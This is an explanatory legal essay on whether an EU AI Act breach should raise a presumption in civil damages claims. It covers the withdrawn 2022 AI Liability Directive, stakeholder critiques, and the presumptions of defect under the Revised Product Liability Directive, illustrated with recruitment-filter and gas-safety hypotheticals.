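# Should a breach of the EU AI Act trigger a presumption in civil claims for AI damage?

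## How would a breach of the AI Act have counted under the 2022 proposal?

The AI Liability Directive was a draft European Union law on compensation for damage caused by artificial intelligence. The European Commission published it on 28 September 2022 as the *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) and withdrew it in 2025, so it never became law. Under the draft, if a claimant showed that a company had broken certain rules, including those of the EU's AI Act, courts would under some conditions have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. This presumption would have been rebuttable, meaning that the defendant could have tried to disprove it.

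Each member state has its own law on compensation, but the basic pattern is much the same. Under fault-based liability, the claimant must prove a negligent or intentional wrong, the damage, and a causal link. She usually bears the burden of proof, so she loses if the judge remains unsure about any of these. For some activities, such as driving a car or running a nuclear plant, national laws impose strict liability, so the claimant need not prove fault. The 2022 proposal covered only fault-based claims.

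With AI, the causal link is often the hardest thing to prove. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical accident. One of a company's autonomous cleaning robots drives into a pushchair standing in front of a similarly patterned advertising banner in a city, and the baby is hurt. The vision software may have misread the scene, its maker may never have supplied an update, or the cleaning company may never have installed one. The remote operator may have been looking elsewhere, or somebody may have tampered with the sensors. Even if the parents proved one of these failings, they would still have to link it to the robot's decision to keep moving. An expert with the logs could rule out some causes but probably could not trace the collision to one particular input. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), a study of several such cases, also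 finds that the difficulty remains when the defendant cooperates and hands over documentation, training data and logs.

In 2022 the European Commission could only predict how hard it would be for victims to prove claims for AI damage. It acknowledged that no court had yet decided such a case, because most of the systems it had in mind were not on the market. In its public consultation, 167 of 227 respondents agreed that victims could struggle to prove their case against opaque and complex AI. Among businesses, which would usually have been the defendants, 35 of 85 agreed and 24 disagreed.

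The AI Act applies before anyone is hurt. Its detailed requirements cover high-risk AI systems, which include recruitment tools. The provider, meaning whoever develops such a system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, train and test it on data of adequate quality, make it transparent enough for its users, and allow humans to oversee it. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure, and the provider must keep documentation, build in automatic logging, and correct or withdraw a system that does not meet the requirements. The deployer, meaning whoever uses the system under their own authority, must follow the instructions and monitor how it runs. Authorities can fine those who break these rules, but the injured person receives none of the money, and the Act gives her no right to see the documentation or logs.

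In a hypothetical case, a software company sells a filter that sorts job applications. It trained the filter on past applications in which almost none of the successful candidates were women. An employer uses the filter, which rejects a woman's application without human review. The company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the woman wants compensation. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2022) on the proposal also used AI recruitment as an example, and confirmed that the proposal covered damage from discrimination wherever national law compensates it.

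### What the court would have presumed

Article 4(1) of the draft contained the presumption, with three conditions.

The first was fault, in the form of a breach of a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". A duty of care here means a standard of conduct that EU or national law sets to avoid damage to protected interests, which the European Commission expressly said include fundamental rights. So the applicant would have had to prove that the provider's training data fell below the AI Act's quality criteria, and persuade the court that those criteria exist to prevent harm like hers. The second point looks fairly safe, because the Commission described another invented case in which a classroom robot fails to perceive a child with darker skin and injures them, and it named the duty to use balanced and suitable training data as one whose breach could support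 the claim.

Next, it had to be "reasonably likely", in the circumstances of the case, that the fault had influenced the output. This is much less than proof. Recital 25 (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law) gives the example of an operator who breaches a duty to keep an AI system within a set area, after which the damage happens outside that area. *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* (Li and Schütte, 2024) treats breaches of the data, transparency and oversight rules as likely to have influenced the output. It also assumes that the claimant must establish the likelihood, although the proposed article does not assign that task to anyone. The applicant would have pointed to the lack of women in the training data and, if she could get the figures, to the filter's rejection rates.

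The third condition required the claimant to demonstrate that the output gave rise to the damage. The applicant would have to show that the filter's rejection ended her candidacy and that she suffered a loss her national law recognises. She might well fail on this condition if the employer had already cancelled the vacancy, even if the data were very bad.

Once all three conditions were met, the court would have presumed only the link from the fault to the output. The applicant would not have had to show that a filter with better training data would have let her through. She would still have had to prove the breach, the damage and the link from the rejection to the damage. This help is narrow, but it covers the link that the European Commission considered impossible to establish clearly in the classroom case, even for an expert.

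National law would have kept a large role, because the draft did not define fault, damage or the standard of proof. Li and Schütte point out that in some member states a breach of duty does not by itself amount to fault, and the claimant must also show that the defendant was personally to blame. In those states, a breach would have been enough to trigger the presumption of causation, but the claimant would still have had to prove blame to win the claim. Member states would have been free to keep or adopt rules more favourable to claimants.

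### Which breaches counted

For the provider of a high-risk system, Article 4(2) narrowed the first condition to a closed list. The claimant had to show at least one of these failures:

- the provider developed the system on training, validation or testing data that did not meet the AI Act's quality criteria;
- the design did not meet the Act's transparency requirements;
- the design did not allow people to oversee the system effectively while it was in use;
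- the system did not reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for its intended purpose;
- the provider did not immediately correct, withdraw or recall a system that broke the requirements.

The applicant's case falls under the first item. The court would also have had to consider the provider's risk management, including its decisions on whether to adopt particular measures. The provider's records would have helped its defence if they showed that it tested for unequal rejection rates and acted on the results, but they would have been among the applicant's strongest evidence if they showed that it found the problem and sold the filter anyway.

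Article 4(3) dealt with deployers. In the 2022 text, a deployer was at fault if it did not use or monitor the system according to the instructions, did not suspend it when it should have, or fed it input data that the deployer controlled and that was not relevant to the system's purpose. In July 2024 the Commission's staff sent the member states a revised version, the *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Commission, 2024), to match the final AI Act. The revision required input data to be "sufficiently representative" as well as relevant, made the failure to monitor or suspend a separate point, and replaced the word "user" with "deployer".

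The wording suggests that the deployers' list was open, although Li and Schütte read it as closed too. The first condition was met for providers "only where" the claimant proved a listed failure, but for deployers "where" she did. Recital 26 also expressly allows other duties of care under EU or national law to count against deployers. An employer who ran the filter exactly as instructed would have breached nothing on the list, since the provider chose the training data, but one who saw the filter reject nearly every woman for months and left it running would have been in a much weaker position.

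Suppose instead that the provider had used good data but never filed the required documents with the authorities. The applicant could easily have proved this, but it would not have helped her claim. Recital 22 explains, using the example of a claim for physical injury, that a filing duty is not directly intended to protect against that kind of damage. Recital 25 adds a reason that applies whatever the damage, which is that a missing filing or registration is not reasonably likely to have influenced what the system did. The court would therefore have had to ask which rule of the AI Act the company broke, and whether breaking that rule could plausibly have changed the output.

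### Getting hold of the evidence

All this assumes that the applicant can find out what data the provider used. She may not even suspect discrimination. Grozdanovski, in a 2025 article on evidence in AI-assisted recruitment, notes that the correlations behind an output often do not look biased. He gives the hypothetical example of a college admissions system that appears to select on grades but also weighs where applicants live. Rejected applicants from racially mixed areas could not easily find out why they were turned down.

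Article 3 of the draft addressed this for high-risk systems only. Before suing, the applicant could have asked the provider or the employer for relevant evidence about the filter. If they refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure, provided she presented enough facts to make a claim for damages plausible. Li and Schütte consider this circular, because a claimant needs evidence to prove that AI caused her damage and must prove that AI caused it to get that evidence. The text was slightly more generous, since it referred to a system "suspected" of having caused damage. Still, a rejected applicant who knows only that the answer came at three in the morning would have had little to show a judge.

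The court could have ordered disclosure only of what was necessary and proportionate, for instance the parts of a data set needed to prove a particular breach. It would also have had to take trade secrets into account, and could have restricted who saw the documents or attended the hearings.

If the provider was already the defendant and ignored the order, the court would have applied a second presumption. Under Article 3(5), it would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. In the example, the company refuses to produce its records on the training data, so the court presumes that the data fell below the required quality. That satisfies the first condition of Article 4(1). If the other two hold, the court also presumes that the bad data led to the rejection. The applicant could thus have established both the breach and its effect on the output without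 seeing the data, unless the company produced evidence to the contrary.

A company risked nothing under Article 3(5) by turning down the applicant's own request before any court was involved. The article also did not apply to a company outside the lawsuit. If she had sued only the employer while the software company held the records, she would first have had to make all proportionate attempts to get them from the employer, and a refusal by the software company would not have triggered the presumption. Li and Schütte conclude that such third parties had no incentive to comply. That goes slightly too far, because national courts have their own means of enforcing orders, as recital 21 notes, although the draft added no new ones.

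The presumption concerned evidence "at its disposal", and a provider that never kept logs has none to withhold. Article 4(2) did not list record-keeping separately either. The European Commission expected disclosure to give companies a further reason to keep proper records, but the rules may have given careless companies a reason not to.

### Where the presumption stopped

Even if the three conditions were met, Article 4(4) let the defendant in a high-risk case block the presumption by showing that the claimant could reasonably access enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link herself. Our provider might have argued that it had handed over its logs and data documentation, and that any competent expert could use them to prove the link. If that argument had succeeded, the applicant could still have pursued her claim, but under the ordinary burden of proof.

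It is hard to say how often this would have worked. Recital 27 mentions the documentation and logs required by the AI Act as a possible source of sufficient evidence. Every high-risk system is supposed to have those, so a court that read the exception broadly could have made the presumption unavailable in most cases. But if the European Commission was right about what experts can establish, the exception would seldom have applied to complex systems. In a policy brief on the draft, the think tank cep called it completely unclear what evidence would be "sufficient" and when a claimant could "reasonably" access it.

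For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption in Article 4(5) would have applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the causal link. She would not have had to explain how the technology worked or why it was opaque. But she would have had no right to disclosure under Article 3, and as Li and Schütte observe, the records might not exist, since the AI Act does not require them for such systems. The law firm Hogan Lovells expected courts in different countries to apply open-ended terms of this sort differently. The EU's Court of Justice would have made the final decision on their meaning, probably years later.

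Article 4(6) would have further protected private users. Someone using AI for personal purposes would have faced the presumption only if they had materially interfered with the way the system operated, or had been required and able to set its operating conditions and had failed to do so. A person who bought a robot lawnmower and simply started it would not have faced the presumption.

Recital 15 contains a much larger exclusion, for damage that a human causes after merely taking an AI system's advice into account. The European Commission saw no need to cover such damage because it reasoned that the damage can be traced to a human decision in the ordinary way. The exclusion would have applied if the filter had only given the applicant a low score, and a recruiter had read the score, looked at her CV and turned her down. Li and Schütte give the example of a doctor using a diagnostic tool. The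 draft covers a doctor who operates the tool wrongly and so receives bad advice, because the doctor has influenced the output, but not one who makes a wrong assessment based on the tool's advice. In their view, a patient could still have used the draft against the tool's provider if the provider's own fault had affected the advice.

This would have mattered a great deal for recruitment, because many employers could put a person between the filter and the rejection letter. The recital does not specify how much that person has to think. A recruiter who spends two seconds confirming each low score has arguably made no assessment, but the employer would surely have argued that a human made the decision.

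In the original example no human was involved, so the applicant would have got her presumption, and Article 4(7) would then have let the provider rebut it. The main way to do so, described in Recital 30, was to show that the fault could not have caused the damage. The European Commission also mentioned proof that something else had caused it. The provider would probably have succeeded with logs showing that the job required a professional licence, that the applicant had none, and that a fixed rule rejected everyone without a licence before the trained part of the filter was used. It might instead have retrained the filter on representative data and shown that the new version rejected her too. This is weaker evidence, because two training runs on similar data can treat a borderline candidate differently, and whether it sufficed would have depended on the national standard of proof. The European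 Commission maintained that the draft did not reverse the burden of proof, and the applicant would indeed have had to prove a good deal before the presumption applied. But on the one link that the court presumed, the provider would then have had to overcome the filter's opacity.

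## Was the presumption too harsh on companies or too weak for victims?

In *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives* (2023), BusinessEurope objected on behalf of 40 national industry associations that the presumption would make defendants "prove a negative". It called the result "guilty until proven innocent".

That slogan is unfair, because the claimant first had to establish a relevant breach and prove her damage. But BusinessEurope had a point about the link between the breach and the output. If nobody can work out why the recruitment filter rejected the applicant, one side has to lose. Under the ordinary burden of proof it is the applicant, whereas under the draft it would have been the provider, as long as the provider had broken a rule whose breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the filter.

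BusinessEurope wanted to leave this risk with the claimant. It argued that lawmakers should ease the burden of proof only where they can show a need, and that the Commission could not point to a single court case. DIGITALEUROPE (2022), which represents digital technology companies, also noted that there were few AI lawsuits. The shortage of lawsuits is weak evidence that claimants don't need help, because the technology is so new and people who cannot prove a claim tend not to bring one.

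Eurochambres, which represents Europe's chambers of commerce, welcomed the choice of a mild tool in *European Commission's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (2023). It pointed out that businesses harmed by AI could also claim under the draft directive, whereas only natural persons can claim under EU product liability law.

### Lawsuits over minor breaches

BusinessEurope asked that the presumption apply only when the breach of the AI Act was relevant to the damage. The draft already required this, so the presumption would not have applied to a provider just because it filed its papers late.

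The broadly worded duties are harder to defend. A high-risk system, for example, must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Suppose the filter wrongly rejects four in every hundred qualified applicants. The provider may have considered this appropriate when it sold the filter, but a judge hearing a claim from one of those rejected may disagree. An authority deciding on a fine would have to interpret the same word, but a damages claim lets any injured person raise the question in any of 27 national legal systems. The Commission's draft contained no safe harbours, which are standards a company can meet to be sure of its legal position. The law professor Philipp Hacker proposed them, with numerical thresholds where possible (Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*).

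Insurers raised a more technical objection. In *Key messages on European Commission's proposal on the AI Liability Directive*, Insurance Europe warned that the draft turned the AI Act's requirements into "a sort of obligation of result", so that missing the required result would count as a failure even without fault under national law. Eurochambres made much the same point. Many national laws treat whether a company broke a rule and whether it was to blame as separate questions, and Eurochambres feared that the draft would merge them and greatly increase liability.

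Li and Schütte read the draft as leaving proof of fault to national law. They are probably right, though the wording was confusing because Article 1(3) preserved national definitions of fault "other than in respect of what is provided for in Articles 3 and 4", the two articles at issue. Eurochambres suggested replacing "fault" in Article 4(1) with "non-compliance with a relevant duty of care". On Li and Schütte's reading, this change would not have disadvantaged victims.

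BusinessEurope also wanted to confine the presumption to high-risk systems, which the Commission estimates make up only 5 to 15% of all AI systems. It thought the presumption inappropriate for the rest because the AI Act imposes so few requirements on them. But this also meant that a claimant would have few breaches of the Act to rely on. For the presumption to apply, she would usually have had to find a duty elsewhere, such as in national traffic rules, and the court would have had to consider the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

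### Fines and damages for the same breach

A company could have paid a fine under the AI Act and then faced a damages claim over the same breach. Neither BusinessEurope nor Eurochambres made this complaint in its paper. The closest argument is in a joint statement by twelve associations, including CCIA Europe and DOT Europe, published as MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). The associations listed the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation and several other laws that apply to AI simultaneously, and said that their combined impact was still unknown. They did not discuss the presumption.

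Companies would have had a weak case if they had complained about paying twice for the same breach. A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist pays a fine to the state and compensation to the cyclist, and few people would call this paying twice. The draft also made existing national claims for damages easier to prove rather than creating new ones. But a company's total bill would have been hard to predict for some kinds of harm. Eurochambres noted that it is often unclear when someone has violated a fundamental right, and the draft left the question of which violations deserve compensation to national law.

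The twelve associations also worried about the contracts businesses use to divide liability along a supply chain. The draft applied only to non-contractual claims. In France, as Li and Schütte explain, a person who has a contract with the defendant generally cannot bring a non-contractual claim, so the draft would not have helped her. In Germany she can bring either kind of claim, but liability limits in the contract also affect the non-contractual one. The rejected applicant has no contract with the software company. If she had won against the employer, a contract between the two companies could still have determined which of them finally paid.

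By late 2024 the industry's main argument was that the draft had become unnecessary. DIGITALEUROPE, in its *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024), said that the EU's product liability rules now covered software, including AI. Those rules, in the Revised Product Liability Directive, make manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, even without proof of fault. But they cover only certain kinds of damage, and discrimination in recruitment does not fit easily among them.

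### Trade secrets and speculative claims

BusinessEurope expected "fishing expeditions", in which people without a real case demand documents hoping to find one. It also worried about competitors posing as victims and investors funding mass claims. Eurochambres objected that the term "potential claimant" covered anyone considering a claim, and that most national legal systems have no procedure for demanding evidence before a lawsuit.

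The draft's tests of plausibility and proportionality would have kept a competitor from getting the filter's training data just by asking. Kullas and Harta (2024) add in the cep policy brief *AI Liability* that EU law already had similar disclosure rules for cartel damages, intellectual property and collective actions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has held that a cartel victim seeking disclosure must show, based on concrete evidence, a certain but not overwhelming probability of a claim. If courts had applied this test to AI, claimants could not have obtained disclosure through guesswork. Early disclosure might have prevented some lawsuits, since a claimant who sees that the evidence is against her may give up.

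Kullas and Harta still saw a risk of misuse by competitors, because the draft did not define "plausible" and a request for documents is financially less risky than a lawsuit. They would have left disclosure before a lawsuit to the member states. They also criticised the draft for letting only the claimant's side request evidence. A company could try to block the presumption by arguing that the claimant had access to enough evidence, but it could not ask her what she had. The Irish business group Ibec, in its *DETE Consultation on the AI Liability Directive* (2023), had asked lawmakers to consider a matching disclosure duty for claimants. The request was reasonable, and the Commission could have met it without weakening the presumption.

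Eurochambres wanted a separate article on trade secrets, with stricter safeguards that also covered sensitive material such as security and access controls. The draft required courts to consider all confidential information when deciding whether disclosure was proportionate, but its special measures to keep evidence confidential during the proceedings applied only to trade secrets.

BusinessEurope's own amendments went much further. They would have limited disclosure to the records that the AI Act or certain product safety laws require. This would probably have excluded an internal email in which an engineer warned that the filter was rejecting women. The amendments would also have let companies refuse disclosure on reasonable grounds, even during a lawsuit, without the refusal counting against them. That would have weakened the presumption of breach, which was the draft's main means of making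 defendants hand over evidence.

### Having to prove the breach first

Consumer groups thought the same disclosure rules put too heavy a burden on victims. In its *Position Paper on AI Liability* (2022), vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, pointed out that people often cannot tell whether a company used AI at all, let alone a high-risk system. A plausible claim might be easy to present when a robot visibly malfunctions and injures someone, but it is much harder when an insurer's software reads emotions less accurately in dark-skinned faces.

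Their central objection was that the applicant would next have to prove that the provider's training data fell below the AI Act's standards before she could use the presumption. If the provider obeyed the disclosure order, she would receive logs and audit statistics that she could not understand. She would need an expert, and would have to risk the fee without knowing whether she would win. Many people would give up at this point, before the presumption about causation could help them. vzbv concluded that the Commission had been thinking mainly of companies as claimants.

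The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) had reached a similar view on the day the Commission published the draft. In *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022), BEUC said that consumers would find the new rules "practically impossible" to use. It said they would be better protected if a lawnmower shredded their shoes than if a credit scoring system discriminated against them, because a claim over a defective lawnmower does not require proof of fault. Its position paper, *Proposal for an AI Liability Directive* (2023), gave the example of an insurer that refuses someone a policy because its AI relied on biased or incorrect data.

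Credit scoring raises a further difficulty. The draft excluded damage from human decisions that merely took AI advice into account, and a bank employee often makes the final decision. Kullas and Harta thought courts might still have applied the draft in such cases. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under data protection law, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in what the bank does. By analogy, they argued, a provider could not have avoided the draft's rules just by telling its customers to treat the output as information.

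The presumption of breach would have helped against a defendant who ignored a disclosure order, but not against one who handed over ten thousand pages. Article 6 was more useful because it would have let consumer organisations bring collective actions, so hundreds of rejected applicants could have shared one expert. vzbv considered it essential, while Eurochambres wanted to delete it. But the draft did not make an authority's finding of a breach binding on civil courts, so a claimant might still have had to prove a breach for which the defendant had already been fined. The consumer groups' objection is therefore strongest for one person with a modest loss, and much weaker for a large group or a company with its own engineers.

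vzbv wanted strict liability with compulsory insurance, at least for high-risk uses. It would have been enough for the victim to show that a system, used as intended, had caused the kind of damage typically to be expected from it. vzbv compared this to the liability of people who keep cars or dogs, which are never fully under control. PEOPIL, in *Personal Injury Litigation in the Digital Age* (2024), took a similar position for injuries and deaths. This association of personal injury lawyers preferred strict liability, and otherwise wanted to reverse the burden of proof, or at least introduce presumptions, for fault and causation. With a full reversal, an injured person would not have had to show that the training data was bad, because the company would have had to show that it had taken proper care. PEOPIL also refused to weigh victims' fundamental rights against the industry's finances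 or the pace of innovation.

Strict liability suits a delivery robot better than a recruitment filter. If a hundred people apply for one job, the filter has to reject nearly all of them, and they cannot all be entitled to compensation. Hacker's proposal would have dealt with this by reserving truly strict liability for high-risk systems that should not harm anyone, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. For systems that unavoidably harm some people by ranking and rejecting them, he proposed rebuttable presumptions of fault or defectiveness, and of causality. This would have spared the applicant the step that vzbv considered hopeless, and the provider could still have defended itself by showing that its data was sound.

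### Why the Commission chose the mildest tool

The European Commission considered strict liability, a reversed burden of proof and presumptions that the defendant could not rebut. It chose rebuttable presumptions as the "least interventionist tool". These were already familiar to national courts and did not change each country's definitions of fault and damage. The Commission feared that fully reversing the burden of proof would expose companies to higher liability risks and slow innovation. It also thought strict liability premature, because the systems most likely to endanger the public were not yet widely available.

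The European Commission planned to reconsider strict liability and compulsory insurance five years after the deadline for member states to adopt the rules. Member states would have had two years to adopt them, so the review would have come about seven years after the directive entered into force. BusinessEurope did not want strict liability, but it did want an evaluation after three years.

vzbv called the proposal unambitious and noted that every group in the Commission's consultation except larger businesses had preferred strict liability. It also rejected the argument about innovation. If politicians and manufacturers trust AI so little that they set lower liability standards for it than for other products, vzbv asked, why should the public trust it more?

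Part of this dispute is about which victims to compare victims of AI with. The Commission wanted them to be as well protected as other victims, who have to prove fault in fault-based claims. vzbv compared them with people harmed by "products in general", who do not have to prove fault. It took this comparison from the explanatory memorandum, in which the Commission promised victims of AI equivalent protection. The Commission answered that its separate product liability proposal covered defective AI products, but that proposal did not help people whose kind of damage fell outside it.

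### Borrowing the categories of the AI Act

Hacker called the Commission's two liability proposals "half-hearted" because they relied mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions. He also criticised the use of the AI Act's high-risk category, which in his view confuses risks to society with risks to individuals. A system that is harmless to almost everyone can still seriously harm one person. He thought the category left out some dangerous uses and, in the versions of the AI Act then under discussion, covered too many general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

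Belgium raised a related problem in its 2024 comments to the Council of the EU. It doubted that causation is any easier to prove for a low-risk system, and asked why victims of AI practices banned by the AI Act should get no help. Belgium overstated the second point, because Article 4(5) covered any system that was not high-risk, which would seem to include banned ones. But the victim of a banned social scoring system, unlike the victim of a lawful high-risk system, would have had no right to disclosure under the draft and could have relied on the presumption only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

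An obvious remedy for part of this was to extend disclosure to all AI systems. Kullas and Harta thought it worth considering, because evidence is hard to obtain whatever the system's category. Li and Schütte opposed it because providers of lower-risk systems would start keeping extensive logs in case someone sued them, a burden the AI Act had deliberately spared them.

Because the list of breaches was closed, a claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system could rely only on the five listed failures. Against the provider of any other system, she could rely on any suitable duty of care in EU or national law, if she met the extra condition. Oddly, this meant that a high-risk provider that had been careless in a way the list did not mention was better protected from the presumption than the provider of a less dangerous system. The list gave companies certainty, but Li and Schütte observe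 that it also meant the draft could be only as effective as the AI Act's own requirements.

Even with the presumption, two applicants rejected by the same filter could have had different results in different countries, because some countries would also have required proof of personal blame. Li and Schütte concluded that the relief for claimants "can be very limited" and that the draft was a liability framework in name only.

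### Would companies have obeyed the AI Act more carefully?

The European Commission argued that the draft would help to enforce the AI Act, because companies that broke the Act would be easier to sue. Kullas and Harta agreed that easier claims would give providers and deployers a stronger reason to comply. This is plausible for the duties on the two lists, but the draft would have added little incentive to comply with duties such as registration, whose breach could not trigger the presumption.

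The strength of the incentive would have depended on how often victims sued and won. vzbv warned that if victims face hurdles that are too high, careless suppliers save the cost of precautions, pay no compensation and gain an advantage over more responsible competitors. The German industry federation BDI, in *AI Liability Directive*, feared instead that excessive liability would push companies into "over-compliance with the AI Act" and hold back innovation.

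These predictions are hard to reconcile, because companies had little to fear from judgments if consumers could almost never win. Both sides could have been partly right if companies had spent heavily on lawyers and disclosure in cases that the victims then lost.

None of these bodies had data on how such a rule affects AI companies. BusinessEurope cited an estimate that complying with the AI Act could take up about 17% of the investment in a high-risk system, with another 13.5% for conformity assessments, but companies would bear those costs with or without a liability directive. It also cited the Commission's 2018 evaluation of the old product liability rules. Around 60% of the claims examined there had succeeded, and problems with evidence arose mainly in pharmaceutical and medical cases. Those claims dated from 2000 to 2016 and mostly concerned ordinary products. The evaluation's success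 rate also covers only claims that people had brought, so it does not measure how many victims gave up beforehand, which was the concern of BEUC and vzbv.

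## What does an AI Act breach do in a damages claim under current law?

The European Union's Revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules. Under the new directive, a breach of the AI Act can help a claimant because courts presume that the product was defective, and fault does not matter. The Commission's 2022 proposal, since withdrawn, would instead have had courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output.

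The directive covers software whether it runs on the customer's own device or in the cloud, and recital 13 treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

That was also the rule under the 1985 directive, and few people used it. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, cites only 798 court cases in 25 member states over about fifteen years. He attributes the failed claims mainly to the difficulty of proving defect and causation, which he expects AI to increase.

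### From a breach to a presumed defect

The directive eases this burden with disclosure rules and presumptions. Under Article 9, a claimant who has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The rule covers all products, so she need not show that an AI system is high-risk. Proportionality and the protection of trade secrets limit disclosure, much as in the 2022 draft.

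Some of these rules address complaints that companies and consumer groups made about the 2022 draft. A defendant can also demand evidence from the claimant if it shows a need for it, much as Ibec had asked. The court can make a company present its evidence in an easily understandable form, and Recital 42 covers documents that the company must first create by compiling what it has. But the directive gives no right to evidence before a lawsuit or from third parties. It leaves both to national law, so in many countries the claimant will have to sue before she sees any evidence.

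Article 10(2) then requires the court to presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires;
- the claimant demonstrates that the product does not comply with mandatory product safety requirements that are intended to protect against the risk of the damage she suffered;
- the claimant demonstrates that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances, as when a glass bottle explodes.

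The AI Act is relevant because breaching a safety requirement can lead the court to presume that a product is defective. The claimant must still link the defect to her damage, but under Article 10(3) of the Product Liability Directive, the court presumes that link too if the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. She may therefore need to prove only the breach and her damage, not that anyone was careless. For product safety, this is close to the obligation of result that Insurance Europe had feared from the 2022 draft.

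Article 10(4) offers another way for claimants who cannot prove a breach. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but proving them is excessively difficult even after disclosure. Under Recital 48, machine learning can cause such difficulty, and the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions and can also dispute that proof was excessively difficult.

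Recital 46 of the directive expressly extends the presumption of defect to products that lack the logging functions the law requires, whereas under the 2022 draft manufacturers might have benefited from careless record-keeping. A recall by an authority does not trigger the presumption by itself, but the court must take it into account.

### Which AI Act duties are safety requirements?

Article 10 does not mention the AI Act, so courts will have to decide whether the Act's duties are "mandatory product safety requirements". The main duties on high-risk systems probably are. Recital 46 of the AI Act calls them "mandatory requirements", and *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) describes the Act as structured on Europe's product safety regime. *KI-Compliance durch KI-Kompetenz*, by the German lawyers Ruttloff, Wagner and colleagues (2026), follows the law professor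 Christiane Wendehorst in concluding that a breach of the Act can trigger the presumption of defect.

The practitioners' guide Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) goes less far, saying only that a breach of the safety requirements for high-risk AI "directly informs" the court's assessment of the defect. The difference could decide a case. If the breach is only one circumstance among several, a judge who remains unsure whether the product was defective must dismiss the claim, whereas under the presumption that doubt counts against the manufacturer. The wording of Article 10 supports Ruttloff and colleagues, at least for requirements that concern the product itself.

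That limit matters because Article 10 concerns whether the product complies with the rules. Some AI Act duties cover properties of the system, such as accuracy, but many concern the company's conduct. Ruttloff and colleagues make their point in an article about one duty of the second kind, AI literacy, which requires the provider to train its staff. It is hard to see how a breach of this duty could make a product non-compliant. Untrained engineers may build a bad system, but the claimant would then have to prove what is wrong with it. Data quality is harder to classify because the provider chooses the data during development, but the effects of poor data remain in the finished product.

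A duty in the AI Act can protect both fundamental rights and safety. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which examines the draft Act, notes that the draft consistently lists fundamental rights alongside health and safety as interests to protect. The data rules are meant to prevent discrimination, but in the Commission's example of the classroom robot they also protect a child from physical injury. A breach of these rules should therefore lead to a presumed defect, even though they also protect equality.

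The directive does not compensate for unequal treatment, so a claimant who suffered no other harm has no claim under it. The case is more difficult if a person becomes clinically depressed after an AI system discriminates against her. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as personal injury, but she would have to persuade the court that the data rules exist partly to prevent mental illness, and that a discriminatory system is unsafe as well as unfair. A court might well reject these arguments.

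### A gas explosion

Suppose a software company sells an AI system that monitors the pressure in a town's gas network and closes valves when it detects a surge. The AI Act classifies such safety components as high-risk, so the system must be appropriately accurate and robust. The company tested it only with sensors that worked properly. In the winter of 2029, when these duties apply, an iced-up sensor sends erratic readings. The system misclassifies a real surge as noise and leaves the valve open. Gas escapes into a kitchen and explodes, badly burning a resident.

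She can claim from the software company for her injuries, her lost income and her furniture, but not for a laptop she used only for work. A fire investigator's report of excess pressure would probably make her claim plausible enough for disclosure. If the company withholds its test records, the court presumes a defect. If it produces them, her expert may find that the company never tested the system with faulty sensors, and that the system misses one surge in five when tested that way.

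She must then convince the court that this falls short of an "appropriate" level. This is probably her hardest task, because the Act sets no figure. If she succeeds, the court presumes the defect, because the accuracy and robustness of a gas safety system are plainly meant to prevent explosions. It also presumes the causal link, because an explosion is a typical result of a missed surge. Nobody has to explain why the system took the surge for noise.

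The company could still escape liability if its logs showed that the system ordered the valve to close in time and that the valve had jammed. But if the system reacted too late and the network operator had also neglected the valve, Article 13 would make the company liable to her for the whole damage, and it would have to seek a contribution from the operator afterwards. A liability cap in its contract with the operator would not affect her claim. The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, but this defence is unlikely to succeed for sensors that freeze in winter.

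If her expert could not prove that the system fell below the required level, she could rely on Article 10(4) by showing that a defect was likely. An AI Act breach would therefore help her claim but would not be essential to it.

### Who and what the directive leaves out

These presumptions do not help the rejected job applicant. Article 6 covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. According to recital 24, discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves lead to liability. Even proof that the training data was biased would not give her a claim under the directive. EU equal treatment law is more useful to her, because if she establishes facts that suggest sex discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The composition of the training data might be one of those facts. However, equal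 treatment law may not help her against the software company.

The exclusion of financial losses will also affect people who let AI agents handle their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes. The directive will make a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable without fault for injuries, but not for lost money.

Even for accidents, the directive does not compensate for damage to the defective product itself, and neither did the 1985 directive. Bertolini gives the example of a car whose autonomous driving function fails and steers it into a guard rail. The car is usually the most valuable thing damaged, but its owner cannot claim for it and so has little reason to sue the manufacturer. The directive also drops the old 500-euro threshold for property damage. This makes small claims possible, but they would hardly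 justify paying an expert.

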